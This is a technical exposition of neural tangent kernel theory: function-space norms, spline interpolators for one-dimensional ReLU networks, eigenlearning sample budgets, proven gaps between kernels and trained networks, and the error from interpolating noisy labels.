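Hayou and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent on MNIST to train both the linearised network and the network itself. At depth 3 both learned. At depth 30 both learned only when initialised on the edge of chaos. At depth 300 the linearised network stayed near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, whatever the initialisation, whereas the full network still learned when initialised on the edge of chaos. This failure is compatible with the function sets being equal, since the norms can still become useless for prediction.

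### A single ReLU unit lies outside the space

A network with one hidden unit can compute f(x) = max(0, w·x) exactly, where w is a vector of length one. Whether f has a finite NTK norm depends on the dimension. The slope of f jumps where w·x = 0, and on the circle this kink produces Fourier coefficients of order k^(−2), so the energy at frequency k is of order k^(−4).

The same is true on higher-dimensional spheres. The kernel for training only the output weights averages products of random units, so its eigenvalue at degree k equals the energy of one unit at that degree divided by the number of harmonics of that degree. The eigenvalue is of order k^(−d−2) and the number of harmonics is of order k^(d−2), so the unit's energy is of order k^(−4) in every dimension. A function with this energy has s derivatives with finite mean square exactly when the sum of k^(2s−4) is finite, which requires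 s < 3/2. A unit therefore has just under 3/2 derivatives in this sense, while functions in the NTK's space must have d/2.

The squared NTK norm is of order

Σ_k k^d · k^(−4) = Σ_k k^(d−4).

The sum is finite for d = 2. For d = 3 it grows logarithmically with the largest frequency included, and for d > 3 it grows as a power of that frequency. A single ReLU unit therefore lies outside the RKHS whenever d is 3 or more.

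This agrees with Bach's observation in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) that a single unit generally does not belong to the RKHS. Bach considers the kernel for training only the output weights. Its space is smaller than the NTK's, so his observation does not imply that a single unit lies outside the full NTK's space. The same energy count gives a squared norm of order Σ_k k^(d−2) for Bach's kernel, which diverges for all d ≥ 2.

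*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) conjectures that randomly initialised ReLU networks of finite width have a smoothness of only 1. The energy count gives a higher value, but both values are below d/2 for d ≥ 3, so the conclusion is the same.

Functions in the space can approximate the unit as closely as desired, even though the unit lies outside it, but the norm of the approximation grows as the error shrinks. Keeping only degrees up to k leaves a mean squared error of order k^(−3), and the squared norm of the truncated function is of order k^(d−3) for d above 3. In ten dimensions, reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the squared norm by about 215. The error bound for noiseless labels is proportional to the target's squared norm, so it gives no guarantee for the unit itself, whose norm is infinite.

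Bach's explanation compares how two norms measure a combination of units. Suppose f(x) = ∫ p(v) max(0, v·x) dv, where p(v) weights the unit with direction v and the integral is an average over the sphere. The RKHS norm for training only the output weights depends on ∫ p², while an alternative norm uses ∫ |p|. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over a fraction ε of the directions, p equals 1/ε there. Then ∫ |p| is still 1, but ∫ p² is 1/ε, which goes to infinity as the weight concentrates on one unit.

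A norm that favours a few well-chosen units cannot come from a kernel. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) shows this for a norm based on the size of a network's weights, under which each ReLU unit has norm 1. The sum and the difference of two distinct units both have norm 2, so their squared norms add up to 8. In a Hilbert space they would have to add up to 4, which is twice the sum of the two units' squared norms. Learning methods that favour a few units can take advantage of a target's dependence on a single direction, whereas the NTK's norm penalises such a target much as it does any other function with a kink.

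Finite networks in the kernel regime lie outside the space too. A hidden unit's tangent feature in the linearised model, aσ′(b·x)x, jumps where b·x = 0, while every function in the RKHS is continuous. With more units the jumps become smaller and more numerous, and only the infinite-width limit belongs to the space. Bietti and Mairal warn that finite networks may therefore be less stable than one would expect from the kernel's smoothness bounds.

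### Missing frequencies and smoother activations

The zeros in the table, at degrees 3 and 5 without biases, reflect a limitation of the network itself. A ReLU satisfies max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so for a network with one hidden layer and no biases,

f(x) − f(−x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ·x,

which is linear in x. Whatever its weights, such a network can represent no odd frequency above the first. If the training set contains more than d pairs of opposite inputs, most choices of labels are impossible to fit. The condition of Du and colleagues that no two inputs be parallel rules out such pairs.

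Hidden-layer biases that start at zero add the term (π − θ)/π to the kernel. This term contributes only to the constant and every odd degree, so the table's two columns agree at even degrees from 2 upwards. Another hidden layer also restores the missing frequencies for ReLU. It doesn't help with an odd activation such as tanh, because a network with such an activation and no biases computes only odd functions at any depth.

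Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the analysis to activation functions that are smooth except at zero. Let s be the order of the lowest derivative that jumps at zero, so s = 1 for ReLU. They prove the following for networks with biases.

| Activation | s | Derivatives required | Eigenvalue decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | d/2 | k^(−d) |
| CELU | 2 | d/2 + 1 | k^(−d−2) |
| max(0, z)^s, for whole s ≥ 1 | s | d/2 + s − 1 | k^(−d−2s+2) |
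| GELU, SiLU, softplus, sigmoid, tanh | none | all orders | faster than any power of k |
| Polynomial of degree m > 0 | none | only polynomials | zero above degree m^(L−1) |

Leaky ReLU, SELU and CELU are variants of ReLU that do not vanish for negative inputs. The function set is the same at all depths whenever s is finite and at least 1, so ReLU is not the only activation for which depth makes no difference. For polynomial activations, depth enlarges the set. With m = 2, the highest degree that the kernel can represent rises from 2 with two layers of weights to 8 with four. Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open how depth affects the set for other infinitely smooth activations.

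If the activation is infinitely smooth, the space contains only infinitely smooth functions, but it still includes every polynomial and can approximate any continuous function. The difference from ReLU may be slight in practice. For example, multiplying GELU's input by a large constant and dividing its output by the same constant makes it almost indistinguishable from ReLU. The two kernels then nearly agree on all but very high frequencies, even though only the ReLU kernel has power-law decay.

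### What convolutional kernels add

The fully connected NTK depends only on the angle between inputs, so applying the same permutation to the pixels of every image leaves its predictions unchanged. It does not favour functions that treat neighbouring pixels as related. The NTK of a convolutional network does depend on how the pixels are arranged, because the network applies the same weights to small patches all over the image and its pooling layers average the results over nearby positions.

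Bietti and Mairal study how the tangent features Φ(x) of a convolutional ReLU network respond when an image is slightly deformed, so that the value at position u comes from u − τ(u). For a network with n layers, they bound the relative change in Φ by the sum of three terms:

- a constant times n^(7/4)·√‖∇τ‖, where ‖∇τ‖ measures the largest local stretching or rotation;
- a constant times n²·‖∇τ‖;
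- a constant times √(n + 1)·‖τ‖/σₙ, where ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement and σₙ is the scale of the last pooling layer.

By the reproducing property, any function in the RKHS changes by at most its norm times the change in Φ. Functions of small norm therefore give similar outputs for an image and a mildly deformed copy. For a pure translation, ∇τ is zero, so only the last term remains, and doubling the pooling scale halves that term.

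As in the fully connected case, training the lower layers weakens the guarantee. If only the last layer is trained, the bound is proportional to ‖∇τ‖, so reducing ‖∇τ‖ a hundredfold reduces the bound a hundredfold. The NTK's bound includes a term proportional to the square root of ‖∇τ‖, which shrinks only tenfold. Bietti and Mairal checked this on deformed images of handwritten digits, using kernels with two convolutional layers. For small deformations, the distance from the original image generally grew faster under the NTK than under the kernel for training only the last layer.

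They expect the convolutional NTK's Hilbert space to contain at least as many functions as that of the kernel for training only the last layer, but do not determine exactly which functions it contains. Bietti and Bach limit their conclusion about depth to fully connected networks, because additional layers may improve the stability of convolutional kernels.

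## The interpolator on one-dimensional data

With a single input x, a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, vᵢx + cᵢ),

where aᵢ is an output weight, vᵢ a first-layer weight and cᵢ a bias. Its graph is a chain of straight segments. Unit i bends the graph at its breakpoint uᵢ = −cᵢ/vᵢ, where the slope changes by aᵢ|vᵢ|/√m. This makes it possible to express the RKHS norm in terms of slope and curvature, and to draw the interpolator.

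### Training only the output weights

Training only the output weights leaves the breakpoints at their initial positions and changes how much the graph bends at each one. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that the squared RKHS norm of the function is then a weighted integral of its squared second derivative.

To see why, take a very wide network whose first-layer weights are all 1 or −1, and let p(u) be the density of its breakpoints. Start the output weights at zero and write their trained values as aᵢ = A(uᵢ)/√m. The bends near u add up to a second derivative of

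f″(u) = A(u)p(u),

and the squared length of the output weights is

∫ A(u)² p(u) du = ∫ f″(u)²/p(u) du.

Gradient flow finds the shortest weight vector that fits the labels, so it minimises this integral. The same curvature adds more to the integral where breakpoints are scarce, because fewer units bend the graph there and each needs a larger weight.

First-layer weights usually vary in size, and a unit with a large |vᵢ| bends the graph more for the same output weight. The cheapest arrangement gives such units more of the work, which replaces p(u) with

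ζ(u) = p(u) · E[v² | u].

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) derives this weight and attributes the slightly different one in the earlier theorem to a typo in the computation. If weights and biases are independent and uniform, as in PyTorch's default initialisation, ζ is constant in a region around the origin. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) shows that if they are independent standard Gaussians, the breakpoints follow a Cauchy distribution. In that case ζ(u) = 2/(π(1 + u²)²), so the penalty on the same curvature is 25 times as large at u = 2 as at u = 0.

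When ζ is constant, the interpolator minimises ∫ f″², so it is the natural cubic spline. This spline is a cubic polynomial between neighbouring data points, and its second derivative is continuous and equals zero at the two outermost points.

The integral does not account for straight lines, which have no curvature, but the network must still build them from units, for example as x − u = max(0, x − u) − max(0, u − x). Jin and Montúfar therefore subtract a suitable straight line from the labels before training. They prove that the trained network then stays within order 1/√m of the spline, and argue that training on the original labels gives approximately the same result.

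Other activations lead to other penalties. In *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025) derive these for a broad class of activations and interpret them as penalties on high frequencies, with the activation determining how steeply the penalty rises with frequency.

### Three data points

Take the data (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Between −1 and 1 the natural cubic spline is

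s(x) = 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5|x|³.

Its second derivative is 3|x| − 3, which is zero at both ends, and its squared curvature ∫ s″² is 6. No other interpolator has less because, as with any minimum-norm interpolator, adding a function h that is zero at all three points can only raise the total, here to 6 + ∫ h″².

The table compares the spline with two other functions that fit the data. All integrals run from −1 to 1, and the last column gives the total absolute change in slope, including any jump at a corner.

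| Interpolator | Value at x = 0.5 | ∫ f′² | ∫ f″² | ∫ \|f″\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments, 1 − \|x\| | 0.5 | 2 | infinite | 2 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.6875 | 2.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Parabola, 1 − x² | 0.75 | 2.67 | 8 | 4 |

The straight segments have infinite total squared curvature because their slope drops by 2 at a single point. Rounding the corner over a width of ε gives a total of 4/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks.

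For breakpoints spread uniformly between −2 and 2, and first-layer weights of ±1, the exact kernel formula gives 0.679 at x = 0.5. The small difference from 0.6875 comes from the penalty on straight lines. With Gaussian weights and biases the value is 0.641, because the penalty on curvature is then smallest near the middle point. Williams and colleagues checked the spline prediction on ten points from a square wave. When they trained only the output weights, the network's function converged to the cubic spline as the width increased.

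The spline in the example can also be written as

s(x) = ½|x|³ − ¼|x + 1|³ − ¼|x − 1|³ + 3/2.

Jin and Montúfar find a solution of the same form in several dimensions: a weighted sum of cubed distances to the training inputs, plus a linear function. This requires first-layer weight vectors of length one with uniformly distributed directions, and biases uniformly distributed over a range wide enough to cover the data.

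### Why the full kernel interpolates almost linearly

Lai and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, but they train both layers of the network. For n equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1 with noisy labels, they prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently wide network comes within a constant times √(log n)/(n − 1)² of straight-line interpolation once the training time exceeds a constant times n² log n.

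Training the first layer adds step functions to the features. The derivative of the output with respect to the bias cᵢ is aᵢ/√m where unit i is active and zero elsewhere, and the derivative with respect to vᵢ is the same step multiplied by x. A small shift of a breakpoint therefore raises or lowers the graph on one side of it by a constant. To build a function f from such steps, the coefficient at u must be proportional to the slope f′(u) instead of the curvature f″(u), so the penalty is an integral of f′², which is finite for a function with corners. This agrees with the general smoothness result, since a single input with a constant appended counts as d = 2, for which the full ReLU NTK requires one derivative and the kernel for training only the output weights requires two.

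Straight segments minimise ∫ f′², because among all ways of getting from one data point to the next, a constant slope has the smallest mean square. But the full kernel also contains the smoother features of the output layer. In one dimension, Lai and colleagues split it as

K(x, x′) = 2Σ(x, x′) + (1 − |x − x′|/π),

where Σ is the kernel for training only the output weights, with Gaussian initialisation. Σ is twice continuously differentiable. The bracket has a corner at x = x′, and its own minimum-norm interpolator consists of exactly straight segments between the data points.

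When a kernel is a sum of two kernels, its squared norm for f is the minimum of ‖f₁‖² + ‖f₂‖² over all splits f = f₁ + f₂, where each part is measured in the norm of one of the two kernels. Here the norm of f₁ penalises curvature and the norm of f₂ mainly penalises slope. Halving the spacing between data points while keeping their labels fixed multiplies the curvature penalty of a zigzag by eight but only doubles its slope penalty. On closely spaced, jagged data, f₂ therefore provides most of the fit.

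In the three-point example, the full kernel gives 0.569 at x = 0.5, between the values given by straight segments (0.5) and the natural cubic spline (0.6875). If the outer points move to ±0.1, the kernel's value halfway between the centre and either outer point falls to 0.502. The spline's value at the halfway point stays at 0.6875, because shrinking the x-axis multiplies ∫ f″² by the same factor for every candidate function.

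The proof by Lai and colleagues uses the same difference. They show that the interpolator's second derivative between neighbouring inputs is at most of order √(log n). If a curve's second derivative never exceeds M, the curve differs from the straight line between two points by at most M/8 times the squared distance between them, which gives the factor 1/(n − 1)². For a cubic spline through noisy labels, the second derivative grows as the inverse square of the spacing, so the spline's distance from the straight line does not shrink as the inputs get closer together.

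Williams and colleagues also give a norm for the full kernel, with added terms in the first derivative, and note that the kernel is piecewise cubic when the breakpoints are uniform. Its interpolator is not a cubic spline, however, because the pieces can meet at corners. Their formula multiplies the first-derivative terms by the mean square of the output weights, but it should divide by it, because larger output weights make the step functions larger, so using them adds less to the norm.

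### The relative size of the layers

Multiplying a unit's first-layer weight and bias by r and dividing its output weight by r leaves the network's function unchanged. It does change the kernel, which becomes

r²Σ(x, x′) + r⁻²(Σ(x, x′) − |x − x′|/π) + 1.

The final 1 comes from the output bias. As r grows, the term with the corner fades and the interpolator becomes smoother. In the three-point example, the value at x = 0.5 rises from 0.536 in the limit of small r to 0.569 at r = 1, 0.627 at r = 2 and 0.641 in the limit of large r.

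The spline theorem and the near-linear interpolation result are both correct, because they describe different kernels. Lai and colleagues use the NTK parametrisation, in which both layers contribute comparably to the kernel. The standard parametrisation moves the factor 1/√m into the initial output weights, which shifts the balance between the layers as much as setting r = m^(1/4). Jin and Montúfar prove that, under the standard parametrisation, training all the weights approaches training only the output weights as the width grows. They point out that this fails in the NTK parametrisation.

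Tuning the learning rates of the two layers separately can also move a network between fixed and moving breakpoints without changing the initial scale, as Sahs and colleagues describe.

Woodworth and colleagues tested how the scale of the initial weights affects networks with 10,000 hidden units and an initial output of zero. They multiplied all the initial weights by α, then repeated the experiment after changing the relative size of the layers without changing the output. At large α, the trained functions resembled cubic splines, and their shape depended on the layers' relative size. At small α, the networks produced linear splines, which consist of straight segments, regardless of the layers' relative size.

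### Two causes of straight segments

The full NTK and a small initial scale can therefore produce similar graphs in different ways. In the kernel regime, the breakpoints barely move. First-layer training adds step functions whose density-weighted heights are nearly equal between two data points, so their sum is a very fine staircase that approximates a straight line. These weighted heights change at a data point, which produces the corner.

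At small scale, the breakpoints move to the training inputs and cluster there. Williams and colleagues explain that when a breakpoint crosses an input, that example abruptly starts or stops influencing the unit. If gradient flow pushes the breakpoint towards the input from both sides, the breakpoint stays there. Many units then bend the graph at the same place, which produces the corner, and the tangent kernel has adapted to the data.

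Their analysis also suggests why the relative size of the layers stops mattering. Gradient flow keeps

aᵢ² − vᵢ² − cᵢ²

constant for every unit, since aᵢ² and vᵢ² + cᵢ² always change at the same rate. Multiplying all the initial weights by α multiplies this difference by α². After a very small start it is close to zero, so any unit that grows large enough to help fit the labels ends with its two layers balanced, whatever their initial ratio.

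Woodworth and colleagues hypothesise that the small-scale limit minimises the total size of the weights. Savarese and colleagues had earlier shown, in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019), that this is equivalent to minimising ∫ |f″|. In the three-point example, the straight segments minimise both ∫ |f″| and ∫ f′², but on other data a function can minimise the first without minimising the second. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Joining them with straight segments gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, with corners at the second and third points. A function that stays at zero until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 also fits all four points, with only one corner. Both functions have ∫ |f″| = 2, but ∫ f′² is 5 for the first and 6 for the second, so only the slope penalty is lower when neighbouring points are joined directly.

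Changing the spacing of the data or the relative size of the layers can also distinguish the two causes. With the three original points, the full NTK solution passes well above the straight segments and approaches them only as the points move closer together. Minimising ∫ |f″| gives exactly 0.5 halfway between the points at any spacing. Rescaling the layers changes the kernel solution but not the small-scale solution.

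## Sample requirements when the labels are exact

Even with noiseless labels, the NTK interpolator can be far from the target, especially in high dimensions. The error depends on how the target is spread over the kernel's eigenfunctions.

### A budget of n shared among the eigenfunctions

Suppose the target is a single eigenfunction eᵢ, with mean square one, and the interpolator f fits its exact values at n random inputs. The mean of eᵢ(x)f(x) over new inputs measures how much of eᵢ the interpolator recovers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Substituting Mercer's expansion into the formula for f gives

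λᵢ eᵢ(X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ eᵢ(X),

where eᵢ(X) is the vector of labels. By the same expansion, the matrices λᵢ eᵢ(X)eᵢ(X)ᵀ add up to K(X, X). The sum of these fractions over all eigenfunctions is therefore the trace of K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, X), which is n.

In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) call this fraction the learnability of eᵢ and prove that the fractions add up to n for every training set, or to less than n with a ridge penalty. Each new example thus adds one to a total that all the eigenfunctions share. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase that eigenfunction's share and reduce the others, so no kernel does well on every target.

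Averaged over training sets, the share of eᵢ is approximately

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the number for which the shares add up to n. (It is unrelated to the criterion for lazy training.) The interpolator recovers nearly all of an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is far above κ, and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. For example, with two eigenfunctions, eigenvalues 4 and 1, and one training example, κ is 2 and the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Raising the larger eigenvalue to 16 changes κ to 4 and the shares to 4/5 and 1/5. As n grows, κ falls and the interpolator recovers eigenfunctions with smaller and smaller eigenvalues.

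For a target Σ cᵢeᵢ with exact labels, the expected squared error is

[n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)] · Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ².

The sum on the right is the error of the prediction averaged over many training sets. The factor in front of it is always greater than 1 because the interpolator must match the whole target at the training inputs, including the part it cannot recover, and it fits that part with the wrong eigenfunctions.

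Unlike the budget, which is a theorem, the formula for the individual shares is an approximation. Simon and colleagues derive it by replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables of the same variance. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) had already derived equivalent error formulas in two ways. The first treats the number of examples as continuous and averages a fraction's numerator and denominator separately. The second uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

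The predictions are nevertheless accurate. On a set of 8,000 MNIST images, Bordelon and colleagues found that the predicted error curve matched the errors of both regression with a three-layer NTK and a trained network. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Sample counts by polynomial degree

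If the inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere, the eigenfunctions of a fully connected NTK are the spherical harmonics. By symmetry, all harmonics of the same degree have equal shares of the budget, so each harmonic of degree k has a share of at most n divided by the number of harmonics of that degree. In d dimensions this number is about dᵏ/k! when d is much larger than k. For d = 100 there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

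The table shows the approximate formula's results for the two-layer ReLU kernel with hidden-layer biases at d = 100. The last two columns give the squared error for targets consisting only of degree-2 or degree-3 harmonics, relative to the error of predicting zero everywhere.

| Samples | Share, degree 1 | Share, degree 2 | Share, degree 3 | Error, quadratic target | Error, cubic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
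| 1,000 | 94% | 10% | 0.03% | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 63% | 0.6% | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 96% | 7% | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | 99.6% | 47% | below 0.0001 | 0.30 |

Learning most of a quadratic target thus takes about 10⁴ samples, and a cubic one about 10⁶. With 10,000 samples, the interpolator of a cubic target has 25% more error than predicting zero, because it fits the cubic labels almost entirely with other harmonics. Simon and colleagues show that the first few samples raise the error for every eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below Σ λⱼ²/(2 Σ λⱼ), which includes every harmonic in the example except the constant.

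Bordelon and colleagues describe the same pattern as a series of learning stages. If n = αd^ℓ and d is very large, the interpolator has fully learned the degrees below ℓ and has not begun to learn those above ℓ. The error at degree ℓ falls as 1/α² once α is large. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units on single-degree targets in 30 dimensions, and the test errors matched both the theory and NTK regression.

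*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a rigorous version for inputs uniform on the sphere. As the input dimension d grows, with the sample size n between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some small δ > 0, the error of kernel ridge regression approaches the mean square of the part of the target above degree ℓ. The kernel therefore learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ. The theorem requires the kernel to give enough weight to every degree up to ℓ, and the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases fails this condition at degree 3.

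No other kernel method with a rotation-invariant kernel can do better at these sample sizes. Any such method predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, xᵢ). Ghorbani and colleagues prove that no weights, even ones chosen with knowledge of the target, can recover the part of the target above degree ℓ. Their proof treats the sum as a network with n hidden units whose first-layer weights are the training inputs. A fixed function of high degree has almost no overlap with the space these few random units span.

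The lower bound applies to fully connected NTKs of any depth, so adding layers does not remove it. Ridge penalties close to zero also attain the best possible error while fitting the training labels almost exactly, so interpolation is not what limits the kernel here.

If the dimension is fixed and n keeps growing, the kernel eventually learns a polynomial of any degree well. Ju, Lin and Shroff (2022), in *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model*, bound the interpolator's error for linearised three-layer networks of finite width in which only the middle layer trains. As the widths go to infinity, their bound for exact labels falls to order 1/√n at a new input, for every target of the form

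f(x) = ∫ K(x, z) g(z) dz,

where g is bounded and the integral is an average over the sphere. These targets include all polynomials.

However, the bound is proportional to the largest value of |g|. For a harmonic of degree k, g equals f divided by the eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue is at most K(x, x) divided by the number of harmonics of that degree. The constant therefore grows at least as fast as dᵏ/k!, so the fast rate does not conflict with the barrier in high dimensions.

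Targets that are not polynomials can still take many samples to learn. Bordelon and colleagues show that if cᵢ² shrinks as i^(−a) and λᵢ as i^(−b), the interpolator's error falls as n^(−min(a−1, 2b)). A single ReLU unit on the sphere has energy of order k⁻⁴ at degree k, which gives an error of order n^(−3/(d−1)). At this rate, halving the error takes 8 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 8.6 billion times as much in 100 dimensions.

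### Why dependence on few directions does not help

Ghorbani and colleagues study inputs scaled to length √d, so that each coordinate has variance one. They show that no fully connected network in the kernel regime can beat the trivial predictor on the target x₁³ − 3x₁ until the number of samples, n, approaches d³. The target depends on only one coordinate, so someone who knew which one could learn it from a few samples. Not knowing the direction adds only about d numbers to estimate.

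The barrier comes from the kernel's rotational symmetry, which makes the RKHS norm of a function on the sphere depend only on its energy at each degree. The cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ is very nearly a harmonic of degree 3, so it has almost the same norm as an equally large cubic harmonic that involves every coordinate. The interpolator therefore has to determine the coefficients of all 171,600 cubic harmonics at d = 100, even though the target depends only on x₁.

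The hidden units show the same limitation, since training in the kernel regime barely turns their weight vectors. These vectors start in random directions, and in 100 dimensions the cosine between one of them and the relevant direction is typically about 0.1. Outside this regime, training can turn them towards the relevant direction, after which a few units can represent the target.

### Proved gaps between kernels and trained networks

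The gap between the kernel and a trained network is clearest when the target is a single hidden unit, σ(w·x) with w of length one. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on a one-unit network learns this target from about d log d samples, with an error of order (d log d)/n for n samples. If σ is not a polynomial, the kernel's error stays above a positive constant for sample sizes up to any fixed power of d.

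That constant can be small. For a ReLU unit in high dimensions, the best linear fit leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained and the best quadratic fit about 3.3%. The kernel's error falls to near 3.3% with moderately more than d² samples. Because ReLU has no cubic component, the error stays there until n reaches about d⁴, where it falls to 1.4%. The gap in sample size therefore concerns the last few per cent of the variance.

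In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove a gap in sample requirements for classification. The first two coordinates of each input are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) if the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) if it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random bits unrelated to the label. Four ReLU units, two for each relevant coordinate, are enough to separate the classes.

The label is the quadratic function x₁² − x₂² of the input. With up to d² samples, every classifier in the span of the NTK functions K(·, xᵢ) misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs, whatever the relative scale of the two layers. The network that minimises the logistic loss with a small penalty on its squared weights has an error of at most order √(d/n), so a number of samples proportional to d is enough. The kernel's requirement of at least order d² samples agrees with the number of quadratic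 harmonics.

For parities, the budget alone gives a lower bound on the kernel's error. A parity is the product of k chosen bits from a string of d bits, each −1 or 1. Parities are eigenfunctions of every rotation-invariant kernel on such inputs, and those with the same k have equal shares. The budget therefore limits each share to at most n/B, where B is the number of ways to choose k bits out of d. Simon and colleagues prove that the error is at least (1 − L)², where L is the target's share. When n is below B, the error is therefore at least (1 − n/B)². For three bits out of 100, B is 161,700.

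This count says nothing about the parity of all d bits, because there is only one such function. Simon and colleagues use the order of the eigenvalues instead. If d is odd, the full parity has the smallest share among the 2^(d−1) parities with an odd number of bits, so its share is at most n/2^(d−1). Reducing the squared error to ε then takes at least

2^(d−1) (1 − √ε)

samples. For 31 bits and ε = 0.25, this is about 537 million. The result shows that kernels fail on the full parity but does not show that networks succeed, and this function is hard for other common algorithms too.

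Some related results identify limits on approximation, which more data would not remove. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that fixed random features cannot approximate a suitably chosen single ReLU unit unless the number of features or their coefficients are exponentially large in d. It also proves that networks can learn polynomials of bounded degree in this regime, although the required width is exponential in the degree. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) proves that functions of bounded norm in certain kernel spaces, including those of some NTKs, approximate two-layer networks poorly in high dimensions.

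### How much the gaps depend on training

The network's smaller sample requirement in each comparison depends on favourable conditions. In the single-unit result, the trained network has the same form as the target. Wei and colleagues assume that training reaches the global minimum of a penalised loss. They prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches such a minimum in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks and under smoothness conditions that ReLU does not satisfy. For targets that depend on several directions, Ghorbani and colleagues noted that small networks can approximate the target but knew of no general proof that gradient descent finds these networks.

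Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in general terms in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*. The loss is not convex in the weights, so a guarantee for the network that minimises it does not show that a particular training procedure reaches that network. The gap in sample requirements between networks and the kernel can also disappear in practice. The 10,000-unit networks of Bordelon and colleagues could in principle have adapted their hidden units, but with their wide layers and NTK scaling they needed as many samples as the kernel.

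More recent theory separates the quality of a representation from the process that produces it. As Li and colleagues recount, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) first train the hidden layer and then analyse ridge regression with the kernel that its outputs define. Their results include an error bound for a single-unit target. Lecué and colleagues (2025) formally distinguish alignment, in which a fixed representation already suits the target, from feature learning, in which training changes the representation. Li and colleagues propose a simplified model in which training can rotate and rescale the features, but they do not prove that neural networks behave like it.

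### When the inputs already favour the target

A fixed kernel can be well aligned with the target because of how the inputs are distributed. The barriers above assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, but most of the variation in natural images is in their low-frequency components, which also largely determine what the images show.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, model this with a target that depends only on d₀ of the d input directions. The inputs have variance r² > 1 along each of these directions and variance 1 along the others. For smooth rotation-invariant kernels, they prove that the number of samples needed for each polynomial degree depends on the effective dimension

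d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

in place of d. Learning the part of the target up to degree ℓ takes slightly more than d_eff^ℓ samples.

The gain comes from larger eigenvalues. As long as the relevant coordinates do not dominate the length of the input, a product of ℓ of them has an eigenvalue of order (r²/d)^ℓ instead of d^(−ℓ), so the eigenvalue exceeds κ at a much smaller sample size. The effective dimension cannot fall below d₀, because the kernel must still distinguish about d₀^ℓ polynomials in the relevant coordinates.

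Suppose d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, learning a cubic target takes on the order of 10⁹ samples. If the standard deviation is ten times larger along the relevant directions, d_eff is 10 and the number of samples falls to the order of 10³. If it is only three times larger, d_eff is 111 and the number is on the order of 10⁶. Extra variance along directions that do not affect the label would not give this advantage, because it would not raise the eigenvalues of the relevant polynomials.

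In the same work, Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, so there are far more quadratic harmonics than training images, and a kernel could recover only a small part of a quadratic target if the images varied equally in all directions. But on the original images, kernel ridge regression, the linearised network and a trained two-layer network with 4,096 units had similar accuracy.

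They then added noise to the high-frequency components of both the training and test images, which made the inputs vary more equally across directions without changing the labels. The kernel methods' accuracy fell rapidly. The trained network also lost accuracy but clearly outperformed them.

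## Errors from fitting noisy labels exactly

Label noise adds error even if the kernel suits the target perfectly. Li (2021) explains in *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* that when the labels are exact and the target is in the RKHS, the interpolator's error shrinks as the training inputs become dense. An interpolator trained on noisy labels also reproduces the noise, and in a fixed dimension more data does not remove the resulting error.

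### Two thirds of the noise variance

Take n equally spaced inputs on a line with labels yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the noise values ξᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Join neighbouring labels with straight segments. At a fraction t of the way from one input to the next, the noise shifts the prediction by (1 − t)ξᵢ + tξᵢ₊₁, which has mean square

[(1 − t)² + t²] σ².

This is σ² at the inputs and σ²/2 halfway between them. Its average over the gap is (1/3 + 1/3)σ², or two thirds of the noise variance.

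This result does not depend on the number of points or require equal spacing, because the average error from noise within a gap is the same whatever the gap's width. For a smooth target, the squared error from replacing curves with straight segments falls as n⁻⁴, so with enough data almost all the error comes from noise. Since the full NTK interpolates closely spaced noisy data almost linearly in one dimension, a very wide network trained to convergence on such data also has an error of about two thirds of σ².

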